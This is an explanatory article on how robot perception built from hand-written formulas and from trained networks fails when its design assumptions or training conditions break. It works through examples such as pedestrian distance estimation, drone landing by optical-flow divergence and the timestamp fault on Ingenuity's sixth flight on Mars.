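# How hand-engineered and learned robot perception fail outside their design or training conditions

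## Two ways to build robot perception, and what each one assumes

Robot perception turns raw sensor readings, such as camera images, laser scans and radar echoes, into estimates of the robot's surroundings, like how far away a wall is, how fast a car is approaching, or whether the thing ahead is a person. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) place perception at the start of a loop they call see, think, act. The robot estimates, plans and moves, which changes what it senses next.

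In hand-engineered perception, engineers write the rule that turns a measurement into an estimate. In learned perception, a neural network (a program with a very large number of adjustable values) acquires that rule from training examples. Both give right answers only under certain conditions. Engineers can write down the conditions for a rule they wrote, but a network's conditions are implicit in what it learned. When the conditions don't hold, the robot may keep producing estimates with no sign that anything is wrong.

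### Why an image is not enough

A camera projects a three-dimensional scene onto a flat sensor and loses the distance to each point, so infinitely many scenes could have produced any given image. Vision textbooks therefore call perception an ill-posed problem, meaning one without a unique solution, as Warren (2021) recounts in *Information Is Where You Find It*. Motion is also ambiguous, because objects at different distances and moving at different speeds can cross the image at the same speed, as *An Empirical Explanation of the Speed-Distance Effect* notes for the human eye.

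The pinhole camera, the simplest mathematical model of a camera, puts numbers on the ambiguity. Light enters through a single point and lands on a flat sensor behind it. The distance from the point to the sensor is the focal length, which engineers usually express in pixels. For an object that faces the camera squarely,

h = f × H / Z

where h is the object's height in the image, f the focal length, H the object's true height and Z its distance. Double the distance and the image height halves. The model leaves out lens distortion and blur, so it only approximates a real camera. Here are three scenes that it cannot tell apart:

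| Scene | Focal length | True height | Distance | Height in image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An adult | 1,000 pixels | 1.8 m | 10 m | 180 pixels |
| A toddler | 1,000 pixels | 0.9 m | 5 m | 180 pixels |
| The same adult through a longer lens | 2,000 pixels | 1.8 m | 20 m | 180 pixels |

Besides a single height, a real photograph shows the ground, shadows, textures and a face that looks like a toddler's. Each of these is a cue, a measurable feature of the input that carries information about distance, speed or identity. But a cue helps only someone who already knows how it relates to the world. *The Concept of Symmetry and the Theory of Perception* states that the only known way to make an ill-posed problem solvable is to restrict the interpretations one will accept.

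Warren objects to this way of framing vision, though his objection doesn't undermine the practical point. Following the psychologist James Gibson, he argues that animals live in particular environments, not among all logically possible scenes, and that physical regularities in those environments make some patterns reliable guides. His best example is a weakly electric fish, *Gnathonemus petersii*, which surrounds itself with an electric field and senses how nearby objects distort it. Each object casts a kind of electric shadow on the fish's skin. For most objects, the ratio of the shadow's slope to its peak gives the distance, regardless of size, shape or material. A perfect metal sphere is an exception. At 3 cm it produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5 cm, and fish trained to swim to the nearer of two objects misjudged the sphere by the predicted 1.5 cm. The rule still works well in the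 fish's habitat because perfect metal spheres are rare there.

### Writing the rule or learning it

An engineer can supply the missing information by stating it explicitly. Suppose a robot's designer assumes that pedestrians are 1.8 m tall. The camera equation then has one unknown left, the distance, and can be solved for it. This is a design assumption, a condition that must hold in the world for the engineered estimate to be right. Other common design assumptions are flat ground and a fixed camera angle. Monocular depth estimation is the task of finding the distance of every point in a scene from a single image. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* that classical methods for this task used shading, perspective, occlusion and defocus under restrictive assumptions.

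A network learns the same task from data. Engineers typically collect images and measure the true distances with a laser scanner or a depth camera. The network estimates a distance for each pixel, a formula called the loss scores how far these estimates are from the true distances, and an algorithm adjusts the network's values slightly to lower the score. Training repeats these steps many times. Nobody enters the height of a door or a pedestrian, but the network tends to learn such regularities if they help lower the loss. It also tends to learn any accidental regularities in the training images that help equally well.

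*The Limits and Potentials of Deep Learning for Robotics* (Sünderhauf, Brock and colleagues, 2018) describes programming and data as two ends of a spectrum. At the programming end the model of the world is explicit, while at the data end it is implicit in the network's structure and values. Solutions can also combine the two. In one example, a system for locating a flying quadcopter, people wrote the filter, which updates a position estimate with each new measurement, but the filter's models of motion and sensing were learned through training.

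Many robots mix the two on a larger scale, in modular systems with separate parts for perception, mapping and planning, some of which may be learned. For example, a network might draw a box around a pedestrian in the image, and a hand-written formula might convert the box's height into a distance. Such a robot depends on both sets of assumptions, because the network has to draw the box correctly and the pedestrian has to be as tall as the formula assumes. Modular designs dominate in practice across robotics, including agile flight, autonomous driving and legged locomotion, according to *VIGOR-MPC* (2026).

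The alternative is an end-to-end policy, a single network that maps sensor input directly to robot actions. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the contrast with two imagined robots. A delivery drone passes information from a perception module to prediction, planning and control modules, while a household arm feeds its observations to one network that outputs movements. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) are large networks of the second kind that take camera images and a written instruction as input.

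In driving, people use "end-to-end" more loosely. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) call the term overloaded in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, because many systems with this label keep internal maps or lists of objects. They are called end-to-end because all their parts are trained with the final driving behaviour as the goal. The driverless-car company Waymo describes a model of this kind in *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025). The model allows end-to-end training and also represents objects and road elements explicitly. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate AI-based layer in the company's cars checks each proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws.

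### Out-of-distribution inputs and breached assumptions

The conditions under which a learned system becomes unreliable are usually called "out-of-distribution", or OOD. Let x be an input, such as an image, and y the right answer, such as the distance of each point in it. The training examples are pairs (x, y) from a distribution P_train, which describes how often each pair occurs in the conditions where the engineers collected data. In use, the robot encounters pairs from a distribution P_test. Learning methods assume that the two distributions are the same, as Paudel (2022) explains in *Learning for Robot Decision Making under Distribution Shift*. When P_test differs from P_train, a distribution shift has occurred, and the data from P_test are OOD.

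That definition applies to whole datasets. Engineers also call a single image OOD when it is unlike the training data. They measure the difference as a distance from the training examples or as a low probability under a model of those examples. Sinha and colleagues warn that the field has no agreed precise definition. Whether an image is OOD also depends on the network. A snowy street may be OOD for a network trained only on images from Arizona but ordinary for one trained on images from Norway.

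Shifts also differ in what they change. If engineers train a drone's vision on daytime images and then fly the drone at night, the inputs change but the relation between an image and its right answer stays the same. Sinha and colleagues call this a covariate shift. In a concept shift, the relation itself changes, which can happen when an important factor the network never observes, such as the lens, changes. The adult at 10 m and the adult at 20 m in the table have the same image height, so the right answer for the same picture can change with the lens, even though nothing in the picture looks strange.

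None of this strictly applies to a formula, which has no training data and therefore no P_train. Engineers may fit a few of its numbers to measurements, such as a camera's focal length during calibration, but the form of the equation comes from geometry. For a formula, the counterpart of an OOD input is one that violates a design assumption, like the toddler in the table. A formula that assumes every pedestrian is 1.8 m tall puts this child at 10 m when the true distance is 5 m. Toddlers are common, so the input is not statistically unusual. A 1.8 m adult in a penguin costume is much rarer, but the formula gives the right distance as long as the software correctly measures the figure's height in the image.

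A reader can find many of a formula's assumptions by checking each symbol, because any quantity the robot does not measure must come from another source. Assumptions built into the equation's form, such as that the object faces the camera, are harder to find. Engineers can also change the robot's environment to fit the formula. In classical factory automation, as Gammelli and colleagues describe it, engineers design the workspace together with the robot so that little unexpected can happen.

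### Unusual inputs, wrong estimates and harmful actions

An unusual input, a wrong estimate and a harmful action can each occur without the others, but discussions of robot failure often fail to distinguish between them.

Suppose a warehouse robot's network has seen only yellow forklifts, and a pink one appears. The network still recognises it and correctly estimates that it is 8 m away, and the robot stops in good time. Tests show that robots often cope with unusual inputs like this. In *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark of tabletop tasks for robot arms, a VLA called X-VLA completed 93.6% of its tasks when its observations were disturbed as it worked, compared with 95.0% without disturbance.

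A network can make a wrong estimate on an ordinary input, because training lowers the average error but leaves some error on individual images. Sinha and colleagues point out that a network may do badly on rare cases even when P_test and P_train are identical, because a finite training set contains few such cases. For example, a delivery robot on a familiar street might estimate that a parked car is 36 m away when the car is 30 m away. The error has no effect if the robot turns off the street after 10 m.

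A robot can also cause harm when its perception is correct. For example, a drone might locate a power line accurately in clear daylight, but have worn motors that deliver less thrust than its controller was designed for. It then turns too slowly and hits the line. The fault is in control, and better vision would not have prevented the collision.

These distinctions are harder to apply to an end-to-end policy, because the network need not output any estimate that can be compared with the truth. When a target object was missing from the scene, some policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* still carried out the original grasp. They may have wrongly registered the object as present, or they may have made little use of the camera. The movement alone does not show which, and *LIBERO-Pro2.0* does not conclude from it that the policies had memorised their tasks.

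### Four kinds of shift

The size of the effect depends heavily on what changes. Across the 17 policies in *LIBERO-Pro2.0*, success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% under normal conditions. Changes made before the task began lowered the averages to between 33.9% and 71.2%. Those averages cover many changes, which can be roughly grouped into shifts in appearance, geometry, sensor and timing.

An appearance shift changes how things look but not where they are. *RoboCasa-Shift* (2026), a test of household robots in simulation, dims the lights to 80%, 60% and 40% of normal strength. Dimming does not affect the camera equation, but it may affect the software that has to find a person's outline before the equation can be applied. In *LIBERO-MAX* (2026), changes in lighting and visual theme generally reduced performance less than the other events tested.

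A geometry shift changes where things are or where the camera views them from. *RoboCasa-Shift* includes rotating the external camera by up to 10 degrees and starting the robot's base a few centimetres from its usual place. For an engineered system, a rotated camera violates any assumption about mounting angle. Moving the target object was the most damaging event for 11 of the 14 learned policies in *LIBERO-MAX*. Even a small change of view lowered X-VLA's success rate, by an amount that depended on when the change happened. With the camera change reduced to a quarter of its full size, X-VLA succeeded in 36.0% of cases when it started in the new view and 51.7% when the view changed mid-task, compared with 68.2% in the original view.

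A robot perception system that copes with changes in appearance may not cope with changes in geometry. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates changes in the scene from changes in how the camera turns the scene into an image. PIE-G, one of the training methods it compares, lost only a little more performance as changes in colour and background became harder, but much more as changes in camera view became harder.

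A sensor shift is a change in the measuring device or in the processing of its output, such as added noise, blur or a new lens. *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) produced one by resizing images. A vision-language model trained to locate objects in photographs of rooms reached a detection score (F1, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms) of 45.7. On the same photographs at 0.8 times their size, the score fell to 24.3. Shrinking an image also shrinks the focal length in pixels, but the model was not given the focal length, so its predictions still reflected the old value. By Zhang and colleagues' derivation, it should then place objects at 1.25 (1/0.8) times their true distance, so that a chair at 4 m appears to be at 5 m. Their plots do show systematic offsets. An engineer who resized the images without updating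 the focal length in a formula would get the same 25% error. Some depth networks use the focal length explicitly to set their scale, and *What the Averages Hide* (2026) notes that an error in the focal length changes their depth estimates by the same factor.

A timing shift changes when measurements arrive or how old they are. On one physical robot, *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) measured a 17.7-millisecond offset in the camera's timestamp and another 32.8 milliseconds to read out the image. The image was therefore about 50 milliseconds old before the network began computing, long enough for a ball rolling at 1 m per second to move 5 cm. *Realtime-VLA V2* (2026) reports that with off-the-shelf cameras and robots, delays of tens of milliseconds can also enter the training data, because the recording pairs an image with joint positions from a slightly different moment. A network can compensate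 for a constant delay, but errors arise when the delay in use differs from the delay in training, for example after someone fits a faster camera. Engineered estimates have the same weakness when their formulas include elapsed time, as when calculating speed from two positions. *Chronos Policy* (2026) gives the network the time at which the sensor captured each observation and the time at which each action should take effect. In simulation and on real robots, this made policies more robust to timing mismatches without lowering their normal performance.

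## Calculating distance from apparent size and speed from elapsed time

Solving the pinhole equation for the distance Z gives

Z = f × H / h

where f is the focal length, H the object's true height and h its height in the image. For H, engineers often use an average. The method in *Pedestrian Environment Model for Automated Driving* (2023) makes a first estimate of a pedestrian's position from two consecutive images and the vehicle's own location. It then refines the distance by assuming that the pedestrian is 1.7 m tall.

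### When the assumed height is wrong

If a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, a child 1.1 m tall standing 20 m away appears 1,000 × 1.1 / 20 = 55 pixels high in the image. Software that assumes a height of 1.7 m calculates a distance of 1,000 × 1.7 / 55 = 30.9 m, which is 10.9 m too far.

Putting the child's true height and distance into the formula in place of h shows how the error behaves in general:

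estimated distance = true distance × (assumed height / true height)

The focal length cancels out, and the percentage error is the same at every distance. For this child, the software multiplies the true distance by 1.7 / 1.1, or about 1.55, so it estimates 5 m as 7.7 m and 40 m as 62 m. It overestimates the distance to anyone shorter than the assumed height, which is the dangerous error for a robot that has to stop in time. It underestimates the distance to taller people, so it places a 2.0 m adult at 17 m when the true distance is 20 m.

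If software assumes one mean height for all adults, the expected error is only about 1 m for a pedestrian 20 m away, about one eleventh of the child's error. Bertoni, Kreiss and Alahi (2020) calculated this in *Perceiving Humans* from the heights of 63,000 European adults, who average 178 cm (men) and 165 cm (women) with a standard deviation of about 7 cm. They also considered teenagers, but only down to the age of 14, when boys have reached about 90% of their adult height and girls about 95%. They call the expected error a lower bound for locating pedestrians with a single camera, but this is true only of methods that rely solely on the person's height, because the position of the feet on the ground gives separate information.

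A one-pixel mistake in measuring h causes a distance error that grows roughly with the square of the distance. If the software has the right height but measures the child at 54 pixels instead of 55, at 20 m, it is wrong by only 0.4 m. At 100 m the child is 11 pixels high, and a measurement of 10 pixels gives 110 m. *Vision-based ACC with a single camera*, by Stein, Mano and Shashua, works out limits of this kind for a cruise control that judges both the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance changes. Pixel errors tend to vary from one image to the next, so averaging several images reduces them. Averaging doesn't reduce the error from assuming the wrong height, because the child is 1.1 m tall in every image.

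Engineers can reduce the uncertainty in H by measuring something whose size hardly varies. *Physics-Grounded Monocular Vehicle Distance Estimation Using Standardized License Plate Typography* (Reddy and Liu, 2026) uses US licence plate characters, which range from 63 mm high in Tennessee and Texas to 72 mm in Michigan. The software identifies the state from the plate's text and colours, with a small neural network as a fallback, and looks up the character height. For a plate 10 m away, Reddy and Liu estimate errors of 1.5% from the focal length, 2.3% from manufacturing tolerance and 2.6% from measuring the image. Independent errors partly cancel, so they take the square root of the sum of squares, which gives a combined error of 3.8%. In outdoor tests over 3,263 frames, the average error at 10 m was 2.3%.

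Reddy and Liu argue that this kind of analysis makes a formula easier to certify as safe than a network, because nobody can bound a network's errors in the same way. But the analysis covers only the sources of error it includes. The 3.8% applies only if the software has the right state, which it identified correctly 94.7% of the time. When the software cannot decide, it uses the national average of 65.1 mm, which makes a Michigan plate seem almost 10% too near. Mistaking a Texas plate for a Michigan one would make it seem 14% too far away.

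### Distance from the point where an object meets the ground

A robot can avoid assuming anything about the child's height if it knows the height of its own camera. Let the camera look horizontally from a height Y above flat ground. The horizon then runs through the middle of the image. The child's feet are Y below the camera and Z in front of it, and they appear y pixels below the horizon. The triangle inside the camera has the same shape as the triangle outside it, so y / f = Y / Z, and therefore

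Z = f × Y / y

If the camera is 1.5 m above the ground and the child is 20 m away, the feet appear 75 pixels below the horizon, and the ground formula gives 20 m whether the person is a child or an adult. Van Dijk and de Croon (2019) give both formulas in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?* and found that the trained network they studied relied mainly on vertical position. The size formula requires the object's true size, while the ground formula requires flat ground and a known camera height and angle.

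The main weakness of this calculation is that it depends on knowing the camera's angle. If the camera tilts by 1 degree, the whole image shifts by about 17.5 pixels (1,000 × tan 1°). When a car brakes, its nose dips, the camera points slightly downwards and the scene moves up in the image. If the nose dips by 1 degree and the software still places the horizon in the middle, it finds the child's feet only 57.5 pixels below the horizon and calculates a distance of about 26 m. It therefore overestimates the distance just when the car needs to stop. If the nose rises by 1 degree, the feet appear at 92.5 pixels and the calculated distance is about 16 m.

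This error grows quickly with distance. At 60 m the feet are 25 pixels below the horizon, and a 1-degree dip reduces that to 7.5 pixels, so the formula gives about 200 m. Beyond 86 m the feet appear above the assumed horizon and the calculated distance is negative. Software can easily reject a negative distance, but an estimate of 26 m looks reasonable even when the true distance is 20 m.

Tilting the camera hardly affects the distance calculated from the size formula, because it barely changes the height of an object's image. Reddy and Liu calculate an error of 0.14% for a tilt of 3 degrees. They estimate that flat-road methods have an error of more than 10% for a tilt of 2 degrees, and that error would be much larger in the example above.

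Uneven ground has a similar effect to tilt. If the road rises so that the child's feet are 0.3 m higher than the ground under the camera, they appear at 60 pixels instead of 75, and the formula gives 25 m. The same error occurs on a flat road if the software mistakes a point on a car's bumper, 0.3 m above the road, for the place where the car meets the road.

A wrong camera height scales the calculated distance, just as a wrong object height does. Suppose engineers take software from a car whose camera is 1.5 m above the ground and run it on a delivery robot whose camera is at 0.8 m. The child's feet now appear 40 pixels below the horizon. If nobody updates the camera height Y, the robot calculates a distance of 37.5 m instead of the correct 20 m.

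Updating Y should remove this error completely, because the feet move in the image in exact proportion to the camera's height. *CHARM3R* (Kumar, Guo and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless found an error when it tested car-detection systems in a driving simulator with the camera up to 0.70 m lower or 0.76 m higher than in training. Even with the new height, the ground formula gave distances that were too long when the camera was higher and too short when it was lower. The paper's mathematical explanation omits the movement of the contact point in the image, and including it reduces the predicted error to zero. More likely, the network that located the contact point had been trained at one camera height and misplaced the point at others. Distances that a network estimated directly erred in the opposite direction, so Kumar and colleagues averaged the two kinds of estimate, which improved detection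 at unfamiliar heights by more than 45%.

### Combining the two formulas

For the child at 20 m, the size formula gives 30.9 m and the ground formula gives 20 m. The disagreement shows that at least one assumption has failed, but not which one. A robot that runs only one of the formulas can't detect the failure by comparing them.

*Estimating distance to an object using a sequence of images* (Stein, Ferencz and Avni, 2007), a patent application from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, describes a system that uses the ground formula to estimate an object's real size, then calculates its distance from that size. The system estimates a car's real width by multiplying its width in the image by the distance from the ground formula and dividing by the focal length. Because the car's real width stays constant while its distance changes, the system smooths the width estimates over many images.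 For pedestrians it uses height, since a person's width in the image changes as they turn.

On a bumpy road, an image taken with the car's nose 1 degree down gives a distance to the child of 26 m and hence a height of 1.43 m, while one taken with the nose 1 degree up gives 16 m and 0.89 m. The two heights average 1.16 m, close to the true 1.1 m, and the size formula then gives a distance of 21 m. Averaging works here because the tilts are in opposite directions. If heavy luggage keeps the nose 1 degree up throughout the trip, every image gives too small a height.

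The system therefore keeps correcting its estimate of the horizon. It combines the original calibration with the point where the lane markings converge, the movement of points on the road and measurements of the camera's tilt. Large jumps in the horizon can mean the road is bumpy, so the system lowers its confidence in the estimate when they occur. To find where a car meets the road, it looks for the dark shadow under the car by day and a strip of road lit by headlights at night. Stein and colleagues calculate that even with the sun at 45 degrees, using the edge of the shadow changes the distance estimate only by the gap between the car's underside and the road, typically 30 to 40 cm.

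### Speed from distance and time

Speed is distance divided by time, v = d / Δt. Robots often measure only one of the two and assume the other.

A wheeled robot can count how many times its wheels turn and multiply by their circumference to calculate the distance it has travelled. This assumes that the wheels roll without slipping. On loose sand with 40% slip, only 60% of the rolling moves the robot forward, so a robot with a calculated speed of 2.0 m/s is moving at 1.2 m/s. After a minute, it has travelled 48 m less than calculated. Skidding causes the opposite error. If the brakes lock the wheels, the calculated speed is zero while the robot is still sliding.

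A robot without a speed sensor can rearrange the formula to d = v × Δt and calculate distance from its intended speed. A drone set to fly at 5 m/s for 10 seconds should cover 50 m, but against a headwind of 2 m/s it covers only 30 m. Flying insects probably have the same problem. They can sense their speed through the air but not over the ground, as de Croon (2015) points out in *Distance estimation with efference copies and optical flow maneuvers*.

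Software can estimate an object's speed by dividing how far it moves between camera images by the time between them. At 30 frames a second, an object moving at 4 m/s covers 13.3 cm per frame. If one frame goes missing and the software does not detect the gap, it divides a movement of 26.7 cm by a thirtieth of a second instead of a fifteenth and calculates 8 m/s, even though both position measurements are correct.

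In *Time to Contact Relative to a Planar Surface*, Horn, Fang and Masaki found several gaps where frames were missing from a video they had recorded from a car at 57 frames a second. They could find the gaps because the recording included accurate timestamps. Software that divides by the difference between two timestamps gets the right speed across a gap if the timestamps are correct. They were incorrect when the Mars helicopter Ingenuity lost an image in 2021.

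### Time to contact

If software calculates speed from a series of distances, an error in the distances carries over to the speed. Suppose a robot drives towards the child at 10 m/s. In a tenth of a second, the true distance falls from 20 m to 19 m. Software that assumes a height of 1.7 m calculates that the distance falls from 30.9 m to 29.4 m, and therefore calculates a speed of about 15.5 m/s. The calculated distance and speed are too large by the same factor, so dividing the initial distance of 30.9 m by the speed still gives the correct time until the robot reaches the child, 2.0 seconds.

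This quantity, the time to contact, can also come straight from the image. As the distance Z shrinks at speed v, the image height h = f × H / Z grows at a rate of f × H × v / Z², which equals h × v / Z. Dividing the image height by its rate of growth gives

time to contact = h / (rate of growth of h) = Z / v

The true height and the focal length cancel out. The child's image is 55 pixels high and growing by 27.5 pixels a second, so contact is 2.0 seconds away. Dagan, Mano and colleagues used this idea in *Forward collision warning with a single camera*, whose system calculates time to contact directly from the size and position of vehicles in the image.

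If the robot uses an accurate speed from another source, the speed error no longer cancels the distance error, and the estimate of the time remaining gets worse. For example, its wheels may correctly indicate 10 m/s while the child is standing still. Dividing the misread 30.9 m by 10 m/s gives 3.1 seconds. If the robot is programmed to brake when 2.0 seconds remain, it will start with only 1.3 seconds left.

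Reddy and Liu's system infers speed from the changing distance, so a wrong character height scales both by the same factor and leaves the time to contact unchanged. However, the system also warns whenever the gap is closing faster than 3.0 m/s, and a wrong character height does affect that warning.

The time-to-contact formula also assumes that the speed and the object's true size stay constant. Suppose a child crouching 20 m from a parked robot is 0.8 m high, or 40 pixels in the image. If the child stands up over one second and the image of the child grows by 15 pixels, the formula initially gives 40 / 15 = 2.7 seconds to contact, although nothing is approaching. The formula also depends on accurate timing. For the child approached at 10 m/s, a lost frame doubles the apparent rate of growth and halves the answer to about 1 second.

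Small changes in the image are also hard to measure. In an example from Horn and colleagues, an object 100 pixels across and 100 frames from contact grows by only 1 pixel per frame, so estimating the time to contact to within 10% requires measuring the object's size to better than a tenth of a pixel.

One method estimates the time to contact without measuring sizes. When a camera moves straight towards a flat surface, every point in the image moves outwards from the centre, at a speed equal to its distance from the centre divided by the time to contact. If the surface keeps the same brightness, this movement determines how the brightness of each pixel changes. The method finds the time to contact that best fits the changes across all the pixels. Shiny surfaces and moving lights break the assumption of constant brightness.

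In artificial videos where the true time to contact was known, the method overestimated long times by up to 20% and shorter ones by less than 10%. It became unreliable very close to contact because the picture changed too much between frames. Merging pixels into blocks let it work closer to contact, down to about 60 frames before contact with 4 × 4 pixel blocks and fewer than 15 with 16 × 16 blocks. But larger blocks made long times less accurate, so no single block size worked well throughout the approach. On video from a real car, the results agreed with visual estimates of distance and motion, but Horn and colleagues had no exact measurements to compare them with.

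### Optical-flow divergence and landing

The movement of points across an image is called optical flow. When a drone descends with its camera facing the ground, the points spread outwards, and the rate at which they spread is the divergence. Pijnacker Hordijk, Scheper and De Croon (2017) define it in *Vertical Landing for Micro Air Vehicles using Event-Based Optical Flow* as vertical speed divided by height. It is therefore the inverse of time to contact. (In mathematics, divergence adds up the spreading in both image directions, which gives twice this ratio.)

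A drone descending at 2 m/s from a height of 10 m and one descending at 0.2 m/s from 1 m both have a divergence of 0.2 per second. Multiplying every distance and every speed by the same number leaves the optical flow unchanged, so a better camera cannot distinguish the two cases. The drone needs another measurement, such as its acceleration or a sonar reading.

Divergence is still useful for landing. Honeybees keep it constant as they come down, and a drone can do the same without knowing its height. If the speed is always a fixed fraction k of the height, then both fall exponentially:

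height after time t = starting height × e^(−k × t)

A drone that keeps its descent speed at k times its height slows smoothly as it nears the ground. With k at 0.05 per second, which Pijnacker Hordijk and colleagues describe as typical of earlier experiments, descending from 10 m to 10 cm takes 92 seconds. With k at 0.3 per second, it takes 15 seconds.

In practice, drones that land this way begin to bob up and down near the ground. Air pushed down by the rotors or blurred images could be responsible, but de Croon showed that the problem arises even without them. The usual controller measures the divergence, subtracts the target and accelerates the drone in proportion to the difference. The constant of proportionality, K, is called the gain. During one time step of length T, the controller changes the drone's speed by K × T × error. Since divergence is speed divided by height, the divergence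 changes by that amount divided by Z. Ignoring the small change in height during the step, the error that remains is

new error = old error × (1 − K × T / Z)

With a gain K of 20 m/s and a time step T of 0.03 seconds, K × T is 0.6 m. At a height of 10 m, each step removes 6% of the error, and the drone settles gently. At 0.6 m, a single step removes all of it. At 0.3 m, the correction is twice what it should be, so each step reverses the error without shrinking it. At 0.2 m, each step reverses the error and doubles it. The landing becomes unstable below a height of K × T / 2, the same limit that de Croon derived with a fuller model.

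Delays worsen the problem, because the controller reacts to a speed that the drone no longer has. In de Croon's simulation with the same gain and time step, but with air resistance and a delay of 0.15 seconds, the oscillation began at about 0.7 m. He also landed a real drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, once at each of three gains, and it began to oscillate at a greater height when the gain was higher. One landing per gain is little evidence by itself, but the order of the heights agrees with the calculation.

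The failure comes from assuming that one gain suits every height, and it can happen even when the divergence measurement is accurate throughout. A lower gain delays the oscillation but makes the drone respond sluggishly higher up. Shortening the time steps and delays also helps. Pijnacker Hordijk and colleagues used a camera that reports changes in each pixel within microseconds instead of taking whole pictures, and with it their drone made very fast landings.

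De Croon used the flaw to measure height. A hovering drone raises its gain until it begins to oscillate. This happens at a higher gain when the ground is farther away, so the gain indicates the height. On the real drone, the median error was 0.28 m, measured on the same flights he used to work out the relation between gain and height. Later work used this signal to teach drones to recognise distance from the appearance of the scene.

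An earlier method estimated height from thrust instead. In a perfect constant-divergence landing, acceleration is proportional to height. If thrust and gravity are the only forces on the drone, thrust minus the drone's weight is also proportional to height. Wind adds another force, which distorts the estimate. De Croon calculated that, for a 1 kg drone, a downward wind of only 1 m/s would make the thrust at ground level match the thrust at about 4.5 m in still air. Wind had much less effect on the height at which oscillation began. In his simulations, changing the wind from 3 m/s downwards to 3 m/s upwards moved that height by about half a metre.

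*Adaptive Control Strategy for Constant Optical Flow Divergence Landing* (Ho, de Croon and colleagues, 2016) describes a way to use the oscillation to keep the whole landing stable. The drone first oscillates slightly to find its height and sets a suitable gain. It then lowers the gain exponentially as it descends, to match its expected height, and adjusts the gain if the actual descent differs too much from the plan. The drone landed stably indoors and in wind outdoors, although its better method of measuring divergence had a typical error of about 0.15 per second, half of a 0.3 target.

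### The formulas and their errors

The distance rows all refer to an object 20 m away and a focal length of 1,000 pixels.

| Formula | Assumption | Breach | Direction and size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from size, Z = f × H / h | The person is 1.7 m tall | A child of 1.1 m | 30.9 m, 55% too far |
| Distance from ground contact, Z = f × Y / y | The camera is level | Nose 1 degree down | About 26 m, 30% too far |
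| The same | The camera is level | Nose 1 degree up | About 16 m, 19% too near |
| The same | The ground is flat | Feet 0.3 m above the assumed ground | 25 m, 25% too far |
| The same | The camera is 1.5 m high | Camera at 0.8 m | 37.5 m, 88% too far |
| Speed from wheel turns, v = d / Δt | The wheels do not slip | 40% slip | 2.0 m/s instead of 1.2 m/s, 67% too fast |
| Distance from travel time, d = v × Δt | The drone flies at 5 m/s over the ground | Headwind of 2 m/s for 10 seconds | 50 m instead of 30 m, 67% too far |
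| Speed between frames, v = d / Δt | Every frame arrives | One lost frame | 8 m/s instead of 4 m/s, 100% too fast |
| Time to contact from image growth | The object keeps its size | A crouching child stands up in front of a parked robot | 2.7 seconds, when no contact is coming |
| Time to contact from distance and the robot's own speed | The person is 1.7 m tall | A child of 1.1 m, approached at 10 m/s | 3.1 seconds instead of 2.0, 55% too long |
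| Landing at constant divergence with a fixed gain | The height stays well above K × T / 2 | The last part of the descent | The divergence may be right, but corrections overshoot and the drone oscillates |

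## Accidents in which engineered perception met excluded conditions

Each error calculated so far comes from one wrong number in one formula. A flying robot runs many formulas at once in its navigation filter, the software that combines readings from several sensors into a running estimate of the craft's position, speed and tilt. A wrong number can spread through the filter to other estimates, and the filter can also discard the one reading that would have corrected the error.

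Published investigations of spacecraft accidents show three patterns of failure: a correct formula receives corrupted input, the software has too little input to work with, or the software rejects correct input. Spacecraft are useful examples because they transmit data during flight and their operators are too far away to take over the controls. These cases can't show how often engineered perception fails, since investigations mostly follow accidents.

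### Corrupted input: Ingenuity's sixth flight

On May 22, 2021, NASA's Ingenuity, a helicopter weighing less than 2 kg, made its sixth flight on Mars. The plan was to climb to 10 m, fly 150 m southwest at 4 m/s, photograph some terrain and land nearby. Håvard Grip, its chief pilot, explains in NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* what went wrong.

The helicopter tracked its motion with an inertial measurement unit, a sensor that measures acceleration and rotation. Adding up these measurements gives estimates of position, speed and tilt, but their small errors add up too. To correct for this, the helicopter also had a downward-facing camera that took 30 pictures a second. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where rocks and sand ripples should appear, so the timestamp had to be right. It then compared the prediction with where they did appear and used the difference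 to correct its estimates.

About 54 seconds into the flight, a fault caused the loss of a single image, and every later image arrived with a wrong timestamp. Because of the wrong timestamps, the software compared each image with a prediction for the wrong moment and corrected errors that did not exist.

Grip doesn't give the size of the timing error, but even a thirtieth of a second could matter. A helicopter tilting at 30 degrees a second turns 1 degree in that time. At 10 m above the ground, that moves the point its camera is aimed at by about 17 cm. Software with the wrong timestamp could mistake this shift for sideways movement. The controller would then tilt the helicopter to cancel the movement, and the new tilt would cause another mismatch.

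Ingenuity swung back and forth for the rest of the flight, tilted by more than 20 degrees and drew bursts of extra power. It still landed safely, within about 5 m of its target. Grip credits the safe landing to two design decisions, along with rotors, motors and a power system that could meet the extra demand.

The first decision was to give the flight controls a large stability margin, which is the amount of error or delay a control system can tolerate before its corrections make an oscillation grow. A drone landing at constant divergence, for example, loses margin as it descends, until it reaches a height where it has none left and its corrections begin to overshoot too far. Ingenuity's engineers had allowed for substantial errors, including timing errors, and earlier flights had never used the full margin.

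The engineers had also programmed Ingenuity to ignore the camera during the last part of each descent, so that its motion estimates would stay smooth up to touchdown. They had not designed this rule to handle bad timestamps, but on Flight 6 it cut off the source of the false corrections. The helicopter stopped swinging, levelled out and touched down at the intended speed.

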